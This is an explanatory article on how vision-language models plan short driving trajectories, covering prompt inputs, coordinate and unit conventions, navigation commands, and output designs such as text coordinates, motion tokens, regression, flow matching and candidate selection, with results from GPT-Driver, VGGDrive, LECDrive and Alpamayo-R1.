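# How vision-language models plan short driving trajectories, and how those trajectories are checked

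## What does it mean for a vision-language model to plan a trajectory?

Motion planning is the part of a self-driving system that works out where the car should be over the next few seconds. Self-driving systems have traditionally used hand-written rules, an optimiser or a specialised neural network for this. Since 2023, researchers have also tried general language models, and then vision-language models (VLMs), which are neural networks that take images and text and produce text. A VLM plans by returning a trajectory, which is a short list of future positions, each with a time.

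### From the planner to the wheels

The classical design splits driving into four stages. Perception software uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what surrounds the car. Prediction software estimates where other vehicles and pedestrians will go. Planning software chooses the car's motion, and control software operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

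*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual layers of planning and control. A route planner picks the roads. A behavioural layer picks a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or stopping at a line, and a motion planner turns the manoeuvre into a path or trajectory that the car can follow without hitting anything. A feedback controller then steers the car along it and corrects errors. A VLM that plans replaces the motion planner and usually the behavioural layer, and in many designs it also does much of the perception. It still receives the route from outside, as an instruction such as "turn left".

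A trajectory is a list of waypoints, each a position that the car should reach at a stated future time. Researchers call the car under control the ego vehicle, and they usually give waypoints in the ego frame, a coordinate system with its origin at the car's position when planning starts. One axis points ahead and the other sideways, though papers differ on which comes first. The horizon is how far into the future the list extends, typically 3 to 6 seconds. Because every position has a time, the list sets the car's speed as well as its path. For example, if waypoints are half a second and 5 metres apart, the car should travel at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. If the distances between waypoints shrink along the list, the car should brake.

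The car drives only the beginning of each plan. *Imitation Learning of Hierarchical Driving Model* (2020) describes a typical mechanism, in which a planning program and a control program run at the same time. The planning program produces a 3-second trajectory. The control program runs more often, and each time it looks up where the car should be at that moment on the trajectory. It sets the steering from the car's sideways error, its heading error and how sharply the path bends, and sets the throttle and brake from the difference between planned and actual speed. When a new trajectory arrives, the control program switches to it and drops the rest of the old one.

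Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its planner produces a new 3-second plan five times a second. Each plan covers 30 metres, but the car drives only about 2 of them before the next plan replaces it. The other 28 metres are still useful because they make the planner account for a stop line 25 metres away and start slowing now.

Engineers call this receding-horizon execution, and they have to compromise on how much of each plan to drive before replanning. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) describes the tradeoff for robots in general. If a robot follows a long stretch of its plan, tracking errors grow because no new observation corrects them. Replanning at every control step makes the robot wait for a heavy model each time and makes its motors chatter.

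A planner's score in simulation can also depend on the controller that follows its trajectory. In nuPlan, a widely used driving simulator, planners may submit any sequence of positions and headings, even one that no car could follow. A tracking controller and a simple model of the car then turn the submission into motion (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). *CaRL* (2025), which trained a planner to output acceleration and steering directly, reports that this conversion can lower a planner's score, and tested this with trajectories that human drivers had driven.

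### The task and its tests

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Driver*, state the planning task in one line:

T = F(O, S)

Here T is the trajectory, O is the observations of the scene, S is the state of the ego vehicle, and F is the planner, which in this report is a VLM. S includes the ego status, which is the car's measured speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate (how fast its heading is turning). Mao and colleagues also include the car's recent path in S.

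A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that outputs actions as well as text. In driving, the action is normally a trajectory. The action head is the part of the network that turns the model's internal state into that trajectory. Many models also produce a meta-action, a short verbal decision such as "decelerate" or "turn right", before or alongside the waypoints.

Researchers test trajectories in two ways. An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with a recording of real driving, without executing them. In a closed-loop test, the car, usually a simulated one, executes its plans, so its errors change the situations it faces next.

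The commonest open-loop measure is the L2 error, the straight-line distance in metres between a planned waypoint and the place where the human driver was at that time:

L2 = √((x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)²)

The coordinates with hats are the human driver's position. If the plan puts the car 12.0 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the right, and the driver was 12.4 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the right, the error is 0.5 metres. The collision rate is the share of planned trajectories, or of their waypoints, at which the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another object. Both measures are easy to compute, but both have faults. For example, a safe plan may differ from what one driver did.

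### Learning from recorded driving

Most of these planners learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving and cut the recording into moments. At each moment the model receives what the sensors had registered up to then and outputs a trajectory. The training procedure compares this trajectory with the path that the driver took next, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. A common measure of the difference is the L1 loss, which adds up the errors in both coordinates over all the waypoints:

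L = Σ (|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| + |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|)

If the model writes its waypoints as text, training instead raises the probability of the digits that spell out the human path.

Imitation needs little labelling, because the recording already contains the trajectory to copy. For *DriveVLM*, Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024) employed annotators to describe scenes and label driving decisions, but took the waypoints automatically from the car's motion sensors. The quality of the driving matters more than the labelling. Karnchanachari and colleagues had people drive by hand, in a natural and safe style, for all 1,282 hours of nuPlan data, because a planner trained on partly automated driving might copy the automated system's less desirable habits.

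A known weakness of imitation is that recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of recovery from a mistake. A small error puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, the next plan is a little worse, and the errors compound. Researchers call this covariate shift, and the nuPlan results are consistent with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 for closeness to human driving in the open-loop test but 0.67 when it had to drive among simulated cars that reacted to it. A simple rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front scored 0.30 and 0.76 on the same tests. The reacting cars followed a similar rule, which may have favoured the rule-based planner, but that planner also scored higher (0.73 to 0.68) when the other cars replayed the recording. Neither planner used a language model, but VLMs trained by imitation have the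 same problem. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and is rewarded for good outcomes.

### Why bring in a language model?

Neural networks that map camera images directly to driving actions are much older than language models; ALVINN did this in the late 1980s. Such networks avoid a problem with the classical pipeline, in which perception errors pass into prediction and planning and grow along the way. But *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three weaknesses: the networks are opaque, they perform poorly in situations that are rare in the training data, and they can't take instructions in words.

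The main reason for using VLMs to plan was to handle rare situations. Hand-written rules cover only what their writers foresaw, and driving data contains few examples of hazards such as a mattress on the motorway. A model trained on a large part of the internet has some general knowledge of such objects, and Mao and colleagues hoped that this common sense would carry over to the road. Tian and colleagues argued more specifically that ordinary object detectors find familiar categories of object, while a VLM can also identify road debris, an unusual animal or a truck's oversized cargo and describe how it might affect the car. VLMs had two other attractions because they use language. They can output a reason for a plan, which engineers can read after a failure, and they can accept spoken or written requests. Researchers disagree about whether the stated reason has anything to do with the plan.

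The people building these systems shared some of the early doubts about them, including whether they could be precise enough. Planning needs coordinates that are right to a fraction of a metre, and Mao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet established whether language models could reason about numbers that precisely. In their tests, prompting GPT-3.5 for trajectories did not work until they had also trained it on human driving. Tian and colleagues reported a related weakness in vision-language models, which were poor at judging where things are in space.

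Speed was another problem. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres in each second a model spends writing out its reasoning. A large model can be too slow even without written reasoning. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) timed LMDrive, an open driving agent built on a 7-billion-parameter network, at 89 milliseconds per decision on a consumer graphics card. Its simulator expects a command every 50 milliseconds, so the agent runs on every other step and repeats its last command in between.

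The third doubt concerned hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things that have no basis in their input. Hallucination in a chatbot produces a false sentence, but in a car it could cause hard braking on an empty road for a pedestrian who isn't there or, worse, a move into a gap in traffic that doesn't exist.

### One model or two

Designers have responded to these doubts with two arrangements. In the single-model design, the VLM produces the trajectory, either by writing the waypoints as text or through an action head. Because one network goes from images to waypoints, training can adjust all of it to improve driving. The information it extracts about the scene is also available to the part that plans, even if that part doesn't use it. However, the large model has to run before each new trajectory is ready.

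In the two-part design, which Hu and colleagues call a dual system, a VLM runs slowly and guides a smaller, faster planner. The guidance can be a decision in words, a rough trajectory or a set of internal features. In DriveVLM-Dual, the two-part version of DriveVLM, a conventional 3D detector gives the VLM the measured positions of the objects that both have found, which helps with the VLM's poor spatial judgement. The VLM then produces a trajectory at low frequency, running asynchronously from the fast planner. If the planner is an optimiser, it starts its search from that trajectory, and if it is a neural network, it takes the trajectory as an extra input.

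The fast planner can also enforce physical limits and safety rules that the VLM does not account for. But Tian and colleagues describe it as using the VLM's trajectory selectively, which makes results from such a pair harder to interpret. When the car drives well, the VLM may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing, and the only way to find out is to compare the pair with the fast planner alone.

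Some systems fall between the two designs. Li and colleagues kept LMDrive's large network unchanged and attached a new action head of 337 million parameters. The large network takes in a new camera frame five times a second and stores its internal state. The head runs twenty times a second, using the newest frame and that stored state, which may be slightly out of date. On 32 short simulated routes, the share of the route completed rose from 37% to 94%. The overall driving score, which also counts infractions, rose only from 28.8 to 32.9, and collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre. The same head running at half the rate scored 34.0, so the fresher commands took the car further along its route without improving the overall score.

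### A short history

The first planners of this kind, in 2023, worked only with text. GPT-Driver gave GPT-3.5 a written description of the scene and got waypoints back as text. Models that read camera images followed in 2024, including DriveVLM, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. A two-part version of DriveVLM also ran on a production vehicle. From 2025, VLAs with dedicated action heads became prominent, such as NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan in road tests. Open models with commercial licences followed in 2026. In August, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on terms that allow companies to modify and redistribute it, and extended those terms to the rest of the Alpamayo family (Mitchell, *Nvidia opens Alpamayo 2 Super for self-driving use*, 2026). The model has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA presents it mainly as a tool for development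 and for training smaller models that run in the car. Alpamayo 2 Edge, which followed in November, has 2 billion parameters and is small enough to run in the car. It writes out its reasoning only when the situation requires it. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera image to trajectory on the company's in-car computer, or five to six plans a second if each starts when the last one ends.

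## What is the model told about the scene and the car?

A planner can respond only to what its input contains. Newer systems have surpassed GPT-Driver, but its inputs are unusually easy to see because the model received only about a page of text. Later prompts replaced part of that text with camera images and kept much of the rest.

### GPT-Driver's prompt, field by field

The first part of the prompt is the same for every scene. It gives GPT-3.5 the role of the car's brain, puts the car at (0, 0), explains the axes, and asks for a safe 3-second trajectory of six waypoints, half a second apart. The answer must give notable objects, their potential effects, a meta-action and the waypoints, in that order.

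The second part describes the current scene. In Mao and colleagues' example, a car is moving at about 10 km/h and has to turn right. The first field lists nearby objects, each with a category, a position and a predicted position. An adult is 1.21 metres to the left and 6.78 metres ahead, and is predicted to move to a point 10.48 metres ahead. An animal is moving beside the adult, and another car is almost stationary 8.67 metres to the left. The predicted positions have no timestamps, though the adult's predicted movement of 3.7 metres is about what a pedestrian walks in 3 seconds. The list also omits sizes and headings, so the model has to infer how much room a car takes up from the word "car" alone.

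The second field is the ego status: velocity, acceleration and yaw rate. The third is the past trajectory, four positions covering the last 2 seconds. The car was 6.74, 4.73, 3.07 and 1.46 metres behind its current position, and the gaps between these positions shrink, so it has been slowing down. The last field is the mission goal, which here is the single word "RIGHT".

GPT-Driver's object list came from UniAD, an earlier driving network that detects objects in camera images, predicts their movement and plans its own path. The prompt has no map, lane lines, kerbs, traffic lights or signs. In the example, nothing shows where the road on the right begins, yet the expected answer ends 5.58 metres ahead and 5.49 metres to the right. The model has to work out that curve from the goal, the car's motion and the turns in its training data.

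### How GPT-Driver learned to answer

Mao and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. Every training example needed a target answer. The recordings supplied the waypoints but no reasons, so the researchers generated the reasons by rule:

1. They extended the car's current velocity and acceleration into a hypothetical path, as if nothing were in the way.
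2. They checked whether any object's present position or predicted path overlapped with that hypothetical path.
3. They listed the overlapping objects as notable, and described when each would come within the car's safety zone.

This avoided much manual annotation, and Mao and colleagues found that it worked well in practice. But the labels come from a geometric test, and the driver may have acted for other reasons. For example, the rule can't identify a red light as the reason for a stop, because the object list has no traffic lights. In the printed example, the hypothetical path runs straight on towards the adult and the animal, while the expected trajectory bends right, away from both. A model trained on such labels learns to report what lies near the car's current course, which is useful but doesn't explain the turn.

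OpenAI's fine-tuning service then adjusted GPT-3.5 to reduce this quantity:

L = −Σ log P(ŵᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here ŵᵢ is the next word of the target answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to it, given the words before it. The target contains the reasoning as well as the waypoints, so the model learns both through one procedure.

Mao and colleagues also tried putting worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. GPT-3.5 could fit at most five. With five examples, the average L2 error was 3.17 metres and the collision rate was 5.30%, compared with 0.84 metres and 0.44% after fine-tuning. With the examples alone, the error was already 2.41 metres after one second. But this compares only five examples with a whole training set, and current models can fit far more, so the result does not rule out that a long enough prompt would work.

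Experiments with images have found a similar gap. *Impromptu VLA* (Chi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter VLM on the paper's own driving clips, where training cut its average error from 6.62 metres to 0.69. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model on nuScenes. Its average error was 9.72 metres without driving training, and 1.23 metres after training on driving questions and about 4,000 trajectories.

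Results for larger untrained models are harder to interpret. Li, Tian and colleagues measured an average error of 5.53 metres for GPT-4o on nuScenes, while Chi and colleagues cite another group's figure of 1.07 metres for the same model. Differences in prompting and scoring presumably explain much of the gap.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues trained GPT-Driver and UniAD's planner on smaller shares of the nuScenes training scenes.

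| Share of training scenes | GPT-Driver, L2 error | UniAD, L2 error | GPT-Driver, collision rate | UniAD, collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.89 m | 5.37 m | 1.24% | 6.86% |
| 10% | 1.20 m | 1.80 m | 0.95% | 1.31% |
| 50% | 1.01 m | 1.42 m | 0.75% | 0.49% |
| 100% | 0.84 m | 1.03 m | 0.44% | 0.31% |

GPT-Driver's plans were closer to the human driver's path than UniAD's at every training set size, and the gap was largest when data was scarce. But with half the data or more, UniAD's plans had fewer collisions. Both planners used detection and prediction modules that had already been trained, so the 1% refers only to the data for learning to plan. A system that also had to learn detection and prediction from so few scenes would probably do much worse.

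### What camera images replaced

VLADBench, a benchmark by Li, Tian and colleagues, shows the change most directly because its trajectory prompt reuses GPT-Driver's template and axes but replaces the object list with six camera views covering all sides of the car. The ego status, four past waypoints and goal are still given as text. Li, Tian and colleagues say the task includes perception and prediction results, but their printed example has none, so in that example the model has to find the other road users in the images.

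Impromptu VLA, Chi and colleagues' dataset of about 80,000 clips of unusual road situations, gives the model three views: front, front left and front right. The prompt includes an instruction to pay most attention to the front view, along with the car's position, velocity and acceleration at half-second intervals over the last 3 seconds. Answers about the car's own decision and about the likely behaviour of other road users have nearly the same format. Each answer starts with a special marker because the model could otherwise confuse the two.

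*VGGDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter prompt for NAVSIM, a planning benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. The prompt contains the same three views and a few lines of text with the car's recent positions, steering angle, speed and acceleration, along with a navigation command.

| Prompt | Scene | The car's motion, as text | Navigation | Waypoints requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
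| GPT-Driver | Object list from UniAD | Velocity, acceleration, yaw rate; 2 s of past positions | One word, such as "RIGHT" | 6 over 3 s |
| VLADBench | Six camera views | The same, plus steering and other vehicle data | One word, such as "FORWARD" | 6 over 3 s |
| Impromptu VLA | Three camera views | Position, velocity and acceleration over 3 s | None | 10 over 5 s |
| VGGDrive on NAVSIM | Three camera views | Speed, acceleration, steering; 1.5 s of past positions | A phrase, such as "Turn Left" | 8 over 4 s |

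All of these prompts still include the car's own motion, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going, while the car's sensors measure its speed easily and accurately. But a model may rely on these numbers and neglect the images.

The numbers can also be given to the model in a form other than text. *2nd Place Solution for CVPR2024 E2E Challenge* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a 2024 driving competition that used a small neural network to turn the car's past locations, velocities and accelerations into input for the language model. Only the navigation command and the request itself were given as text. The images came from a single front camera, one frame at a time.

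Other designs put more into the prompt. *KEPT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model consecutive front-camera frames, which provide some visual evidence of movement. It also retrieves relevant prior knowledge from a store and adds it to the prompt, along with explicit constraints on the plan.

### Lidar and bird's-eye-view features

Camera images show what is present but give distance only indirectly. Adding bird's-eye-view features can help. These are a grid of numbers covering the ground around the car, where each cell encodes what is there. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) computes this grid from camera images with an existing network called BEVFormer. It flattens the grid into a sequence and converts each element into a vector of the size the language model accepts. These vectors become extra tokens, the units a language model processes, alongside the image and text tokens. The model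 still receives the car's past actions in words. Its nuScenes tests leave out the ego status to keep the comparison with other planners fair.

Lidar can be used in the same way, with an encoder that turns its distance measurements into a similar grid. It can also be used indirectly, by a detector that produces a list of objects for the model. Language-model planners often don't use lidar. In the NAVSIM comparison in *DriveWorld-VLA*, all four VLAs used only cameras, while several planners without a language model combined cameras with lidar.

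VGGDrive gets 3D information by passing the camera images through VGGT, a separate network that other researchers trained to reconstruct 3D scenes from several views. At each of the language model's 28 layers, VGGDrive uses the image tokens to retrieve relevant information from VGGT's output, then adds it to those tokens. The system also receives each camera's position and optical properties, expressed in the lidar's coordinate system, but no lidar measurements.

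The effect of the 3D information depended on where it entered the model. The VLM alone scored 86.04 out of 100 on NAVSIM's combined measure of safety, progress and comfort, and VGGDrive scored 88.76. Adding VGGT's output to the image features only once, before the language model, scored 86.10. Replacing the VLM's own image encoder with VGGT lowered the score to 84.45. In a separate test of finding risky objects across camera views, VGGDrive raised the score from 6.15 to 37.49 out of 100. The two scales aren't comparable, but a large gain in locating objects evidently doesn't guarantee an equally large gain in planning.

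### Axes, units and times

In GPT-Driver, the y axis points forward and the x axis sideways. The prompt doesn't specify which side is positive, but x increases in its example of a right turn, so positive x is to the right. In Impromptu VLA, x points forward and y to the left. VGGDrive's prompt doesn't define its axes, but its examples fit Impromptu VLA's convention.

To convert a GPT-Driver waypoint to Impromptu's axes, an engineer has to swap the coordinates and change one sign:

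(x, y) → (y, −x)

After conversion, the last waypoint of GPT-Driver's right turn, (5.49, 5.58), becomes (5.58, −5.49). Forgetting the conversion entirely causes an obvious error, because a point 15 metres straight ahead, (0, 15), is read as 15 metres to the car's left, and a car can't drive sideways to reach it.

Swapping the coordinates but forgetting the minus sign is more dangerous. The last waypoint becomes (5.58, 5.49), the end of a smooth left turn, 11 metres from where the car should be. A car could drive that path, so it would pass a check on steering and acceleration. The mistake would hardly show on straight roads, where the sideways values are close to zero.

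Units cause a similar problem. In GPT-Driver's example, the car covered 1.46 metres in the last half-second, which is about 2.9 metres per second, but the velocity field reads 1.46. GPT-Driver doesn't state the unit, but the figure suggests metres per half-second step. The acceleration field fits this reading too. Its value, −0.15, is the change from the second-last step (1.61 metres) to the last (1.46 metres). The expected trajectory, labelled "constant speed", is about 8.7 metres long, which also works out at 2.9 metres per second.

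Someone who took 1.46 to be metres per second would expect the car to travel 4.4 metres in 3 seconds, half the true distance. The opposite mistake is to enter the true speed, 2.92 metres per second, in a field that the model was trained to interpret as metres per half-second. That input would be equivalent to 5.8 metres per second, twice the speed shown by the past positions. Impromptu VLA and VGGDrive avoid this confusion by using metres per second. One VGGDrive example gives a last step of 3.61 metres and a speed of 7.22 metres per second.

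The waypoint times also need care. Impromptu VLA's sample answer has ten waypoints for the next 5 seconds, but the first is the car's present position, so the list ends at 4.5 seconds. If a control program treated the first waypoint as the position half a second ahead, it would try to keep a car moving at 6 metres per second where it is for that half second, and every later waypoint would be half a second late.

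A model trained and used with one convention can learn it even if nobody writes it down. Mistakes become likely when engineers combine datasets, connect the model to a different control program, or prompt a general model that was not trained on driving.

### Where the navigation command comes from

In a car on the road, the route planner supplies the command. Guo and colleagues use commands like those a satnav gives, such as "go straight for 50 meters" or "turn left now".

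If a recording has no stored instruction, researchers have to reconstruct one from the planned route, if they know it, or from where the driver actually went. The second method can leak part of the answer. Suppose a script assigns "RIGHT" whenever the recorded car ends up more than 2 metres to the right after 3 seconds. The model can then infer something about the last waypoint that no route planner would know. It could also infer when to go from the change of command, because a car waiting at a junction to turn right would get "FORWARD" until just before it turned.

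Whether the nuScenes commands were taken from the recorded path matters for every score that depends on them. Mao and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the mission goal, but their prompt defines it as the goal for the next 3 seconds, the same period the trajectory covers. VLADBench uses similar wording. This wording is consistent with a label taken from the recorded path but doesn't prove that the label came from there.

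One nuScenes example in Impromptu VLA, however, suggests that its command did not come from a rule that looks only a few seconds ahead. The command is "turn left", but the recorded path drifts only 0.67 metres to the left over the next 27 metres. This is weak evidence, because the meta-action given for the same moment is a right turn, which conflicts with the command.

Impromptu VLA's trajectory prompt avoids the possible leak by leaving out the command and asking the model to infer the car's intention from the images. But if the road ahead forks and the car has not begun to turn, the images don't show where the passenger wants to go, so the model can choose the wrong route even when it has understood the scene correctly.

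### When the object list is wrong

GPT-Driver inherits UniAD's mistakes and cannot detect them. If UniAD misses the adult and the animal in the example, the object field contains only the car on the left, and no other field includes anyone ahead. GPT-Driver would probably report no notable objects and plan for an empty road. Its reasoning would agree with its plan, so an engineer who read both after an accident would need the camera images to find the error.

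Errors in position also carry over into the plan. If a stopped car is 25 metres ahead but the list puts it at 30, a plan to stop 4 metres short of it ends at 26 metres and would hit the car. A safety check that used the same list would approve the plan. A false detection can cause braking on a clear road, and a wrong prediction can make a pedestrian who is about to cross seem likely to stay put.

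Detection errors can also distort training. If the driver braked for a cyclist that UniAD missed, the training example pairs an empty list with a braking trajectory. The rule that generates the reasons can't include the cyclist, so the model learns from an example in which the car brakes for no apparent reason.

GPT-Driver's published scores already reflect UniAD's ordinary detection errors, because Mao and colleagues checked GPT-Driver's plans for collisions against the true positions of objects. But they did not deliberately remove or move objects in the list, so the results don't show how many collisions came from detection errors.

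A model given camera images may find objects that a detector would have missed, but it may be worse than the detector at locating objects. On finding risky objects, a VLM that Wang, Li and colleagues had already trained on that kind of task scored 6.15 out of 100, and GPT-4o, without such training, scored zero. Engineers also have no object list to inspect when the plan goes wrong.

Better recognition does seem to help. Li, Tian and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same nuScenes trajectories, adding questions on a different subject for each version. The version with questions about recognising road users, lanes and obstacles had an average error of 1.24 metres. The versions trained on traffic rules, relations between signs and lanes, other road users' intentions, or driving decisions averaged between 1.37 and 1.70 metres.

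## In what form does the model give the trajectory?

A language model produces tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but the car needs positions in metres. Designers get positions from the model in several ways, which differ in precision, in speed, and in what happens when two paths are both reasonable. Hu and colleagues sort the action heads of driving VLAs into four types: language, regression, selection and generation. Their language type includes both numbers written as ordinary text and special tokens that stand for a motion, though these two designs behave rather differently.

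### Coordinates written as text

GPT-Driver writes coordinates as ordinary text. Its tokeniser splits 23.17 into "23", "." and "17", so the model chooses the whole metres before the centimetres. Each choice is a classification in which the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and normally outputs the most probable one. Some tokenisers split numbers into single digits, which turns 23.17 into five tokens, but the order is still from coarse to fine.

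Classification ignores how far apart two numbers are. If the human driver was 23.17 metres ahead, the training loss for the first token depends only on the probability of "23". Probability given to "24" raises the loss as much as the same probability given to "93", although the second mistake would put the waypoint 70 metres too far away. The model has to learn from examples which numbers are neighbours. Errors can also arise near whole metres, where the first token changes. The numbers 23.99 and 24.01 are two centimetres apart, but a model that wrote "24" and then "99" would be about a metre out. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a well-trained model should rarely do this, but the format allows it.

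An advantage of text is that one model can use it for many tasks without new parts. In *OpenDriveVLA*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) first trained their model to write the future paths of other road users, using about 459,000 examples, and then to write the car's own path in the same format, using about 28,000. To make the model respond faster while driving, they left out written reasoning and relied instead on earlier training with questions about driving.

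The main drawback of text is that the model has to produce it in sequence, which takes time and lets errors build up. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens in the recording, but on the road it predicts from its own earlier output, so a poor early waypoint can make the later ones worse. Researchers call this exposure bias.

### Special tokens for values and short motions

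Engineers can instead add tokens that stand for motion to the model's vocabulary. The simplest method divides a range of values into equal bins and gives each bin a token. For example, 256 tokens could cover accelerations from −8 to 8 metres per second squared in bins 0.0625 wide. Rounding to the middle of a bin causes an error of at most about 0.03 metres per second squared. A constant error of that size over a 6-second plan would put the car 0.56 metres from the intended place, though rounding errors usually partly cancel out.

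Binning needs only one token per value. However, the model has to learn what the new tokens mean during driving training, whereas it has already seen ordinary numbers in a great deal of text.

In a codebook, each token stands for a whole short motion, such as half a second of gentle left turn. AutoVLA, a driving model from 2025, uses such tokens, and *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) adapts the idea for the LECDrive model. To build the codebook, the researchers represented each of about 120,000 NAVSIM trajectories as a series of car outlines, measured how far apart the outlines of different trajectories were, and kept up to 2,048 representative motions from the densest groups. LECDrive plans 4 seconds ahead in eight steps. For each step it chooses a motion from the codebook and adds a small correction to the position and heading.

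With plain coordinates, the underlying model scored 86.04 out of 100 on NAVSIM. Using codebook motions raised the score to 87.44, and adding the corrections raised it to 88.49. In the paper's pictured examples, the model with the codebook alone often turned too little in bends and made unsteady steering adjustments on straight roads.

### Why averaging fails at a fork

A regression head, usually a small network, takes the VLM's internal state and outputs the coordinates as continuous numbers instead of tokens, often all in one pass. LMDrive works this way. The output needs no rounding or parsing, and the head adds little delay.

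The trouble comes when the training data contains two good answers. Suppose a road divides around a traffic island and both branches lead the right way. Half of the recorded drivers pass 3 metres to the left of centre, and half pass 3 metres to the right. If the head outputs a sideways position y and training penalises the squared error, the average penalty is:

½(y − 3)² + ½(y + 3)² = y² + 9

This is smallest at y = 0, so the head learns to output a path into the island. Both halves of the data are correct, and more data of the same kind would not help.

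The L1 loss, which adds up plain distances, is only slightly better. Its average here is 3 for every position from −3 to 3, so the loss is the same on the island as in either lane. If 60% of drivers go left, the L1 loss is lowest in the left lane, but the squared error is lowest at y = 0.6 metres to the left, which is still on the island.

A navigation command settles some choices between trajectories, but many others don't depend on the route. At a junction, half of the drivers might wait and be 10 metres ahead after 3 seconds, while the other half go first and are 30 metres ahead. The average of these plans puts the car 20 metres ahead, perhaps in the middle of the junction.

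Text and special tokens largely avoid this problem. A model that writes coordinates can give "3" and "-3" similar probabilities, but it has to output one of them, and the following tokens continue the chosen path.

### Refining noise into a trajectory

Generative heads solve the same problem with continuous numbers. They refine random noise into one trajectory over several steps. Diffusion models learn to remove the noise gradually. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns which direction to move each noisy value. NVIDIA calls both kinds of action head "diffusion".

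Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VECTOR-Drive*, apply flow matching to a path of 20 points, one per metre, and separately to ten future speeds. Training starts with a recorded path Y and random noise ε of the same shape. The procedure picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

X = (1 − τ)ε + τY

The network receives the mixture X, the value of τ and information about the scene. Training minimises the squared error between its output and Y − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded path.

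For example, a single sideways coordinate might have a recorded value of 3 metres and a noise value of −0.5. At τ = 0.4, the mixture is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.9. The correct direction is 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5. Moving in that direction for the remaining 0.6 adds 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1, which brings the coordinate to the recorded value of 3 metres.

On the road there is no recorded path, so the head starts from pure noise and follows the network's output in small steps:

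X(τ + δ) = X(τ) + δ · v

Here v is the direction from the network and δ is the step size. With δ = 0.2, the head needs five steps.

Training still uses a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but of directions, and this average depends on where the point currently is. At the island, the first steps move the point towards the middle, because pure noise contains no information about which side the driver chose. Later, a point slightly left of centre is more likely to have come from a driver who went left, so the average direction there points left. The point ends up in one lane or the other, depending on the starting noise.

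A planner can easily produce several different plans by starting from different noise. But if it draws new noise each time it replans, successive plans may alternate between the two sides of an obstacle, so the system needs a way to keep successive plans on the same side. A generative head can also produce a bad trajectory, since it imitates the range of recorded driving and doesn't check the result.

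How much extra computation the repeated steps need depends on the design. In VECTOR-Drive, the noisy path passes through the large shared network at each step. The path can use information from the images and text in every layer, but separate groups of weights process language and motion. Alpamayo-R1 instead runs a smaller network repeatedly.

### Choosing from a set of candidates

A selection head scores a set of complete trajectories and outputs the one with the highest score. Hu and colleagues give WoTE and SeerDrive as examples. Averaging a path to the left of a traffic island with one to the right can give a path into the island, but a selection head can output that path only if it is already in the set. Engineers can also remove candidates that a car could not follow, and the scoring stage can assess safety.

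A fixed set of trajectories may not include the right one. For example, a set of 2,048 four-second trajectories may lack the slow, tight path around a badly parked van. A codebook of 2,048 half-second motions, used eight times to cover the same four seconds, allows 2,048⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶, though many would be absurd. Designers can also have another head generate new candidates for each scene and use selection only for the final choice.

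### Alpamayo-R1 from camera to trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* represents the trajectory as special tokens in training and generates it with flow matching when driving. Its input begins with camera images, which an image encoder divides into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of 448 by 280 pixels, for example, gives 32 × 20 = 640 patches. The encoder then halves the resolution in both directions, leaving 160 tokens per image.

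Seven cameras would require 1,120 tokens for a single moment, so NVIDIA's researchers also tested more compact encoders. One uses 288 tokens per moment regardless of the number of cameras. Another compresses images from several cameras and moments together, which reduced the count to the equivalent of 8 tokens per image without worsening the trajectories. The main experiments used the standard encoder and only two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto.

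The image tokens, the car's recent motion and any text instructions then enter Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA had trained further on questions about the physical world. The VLM generates a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes, such as moving right within the lane to avoid construction barriers. Further training makes the trajectory more likely to match this explanation.

The trajectory has 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart. At each step the model specifies two values, acceleration and curvature, which simple motion equations convert into positions and headings. The researchers first had the model output positions directly, but sensor noise in the recorded positions made training less reliable.

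During training, the VLM learns to output these values as 128 special tokens per trajectory, each standing for a small range of values. This puts the reasoning and the motion in one sequence, so the VLM learns both in the same way. It also makes reinforcement learning easier, because the model assigns a probability to every token it outputs.

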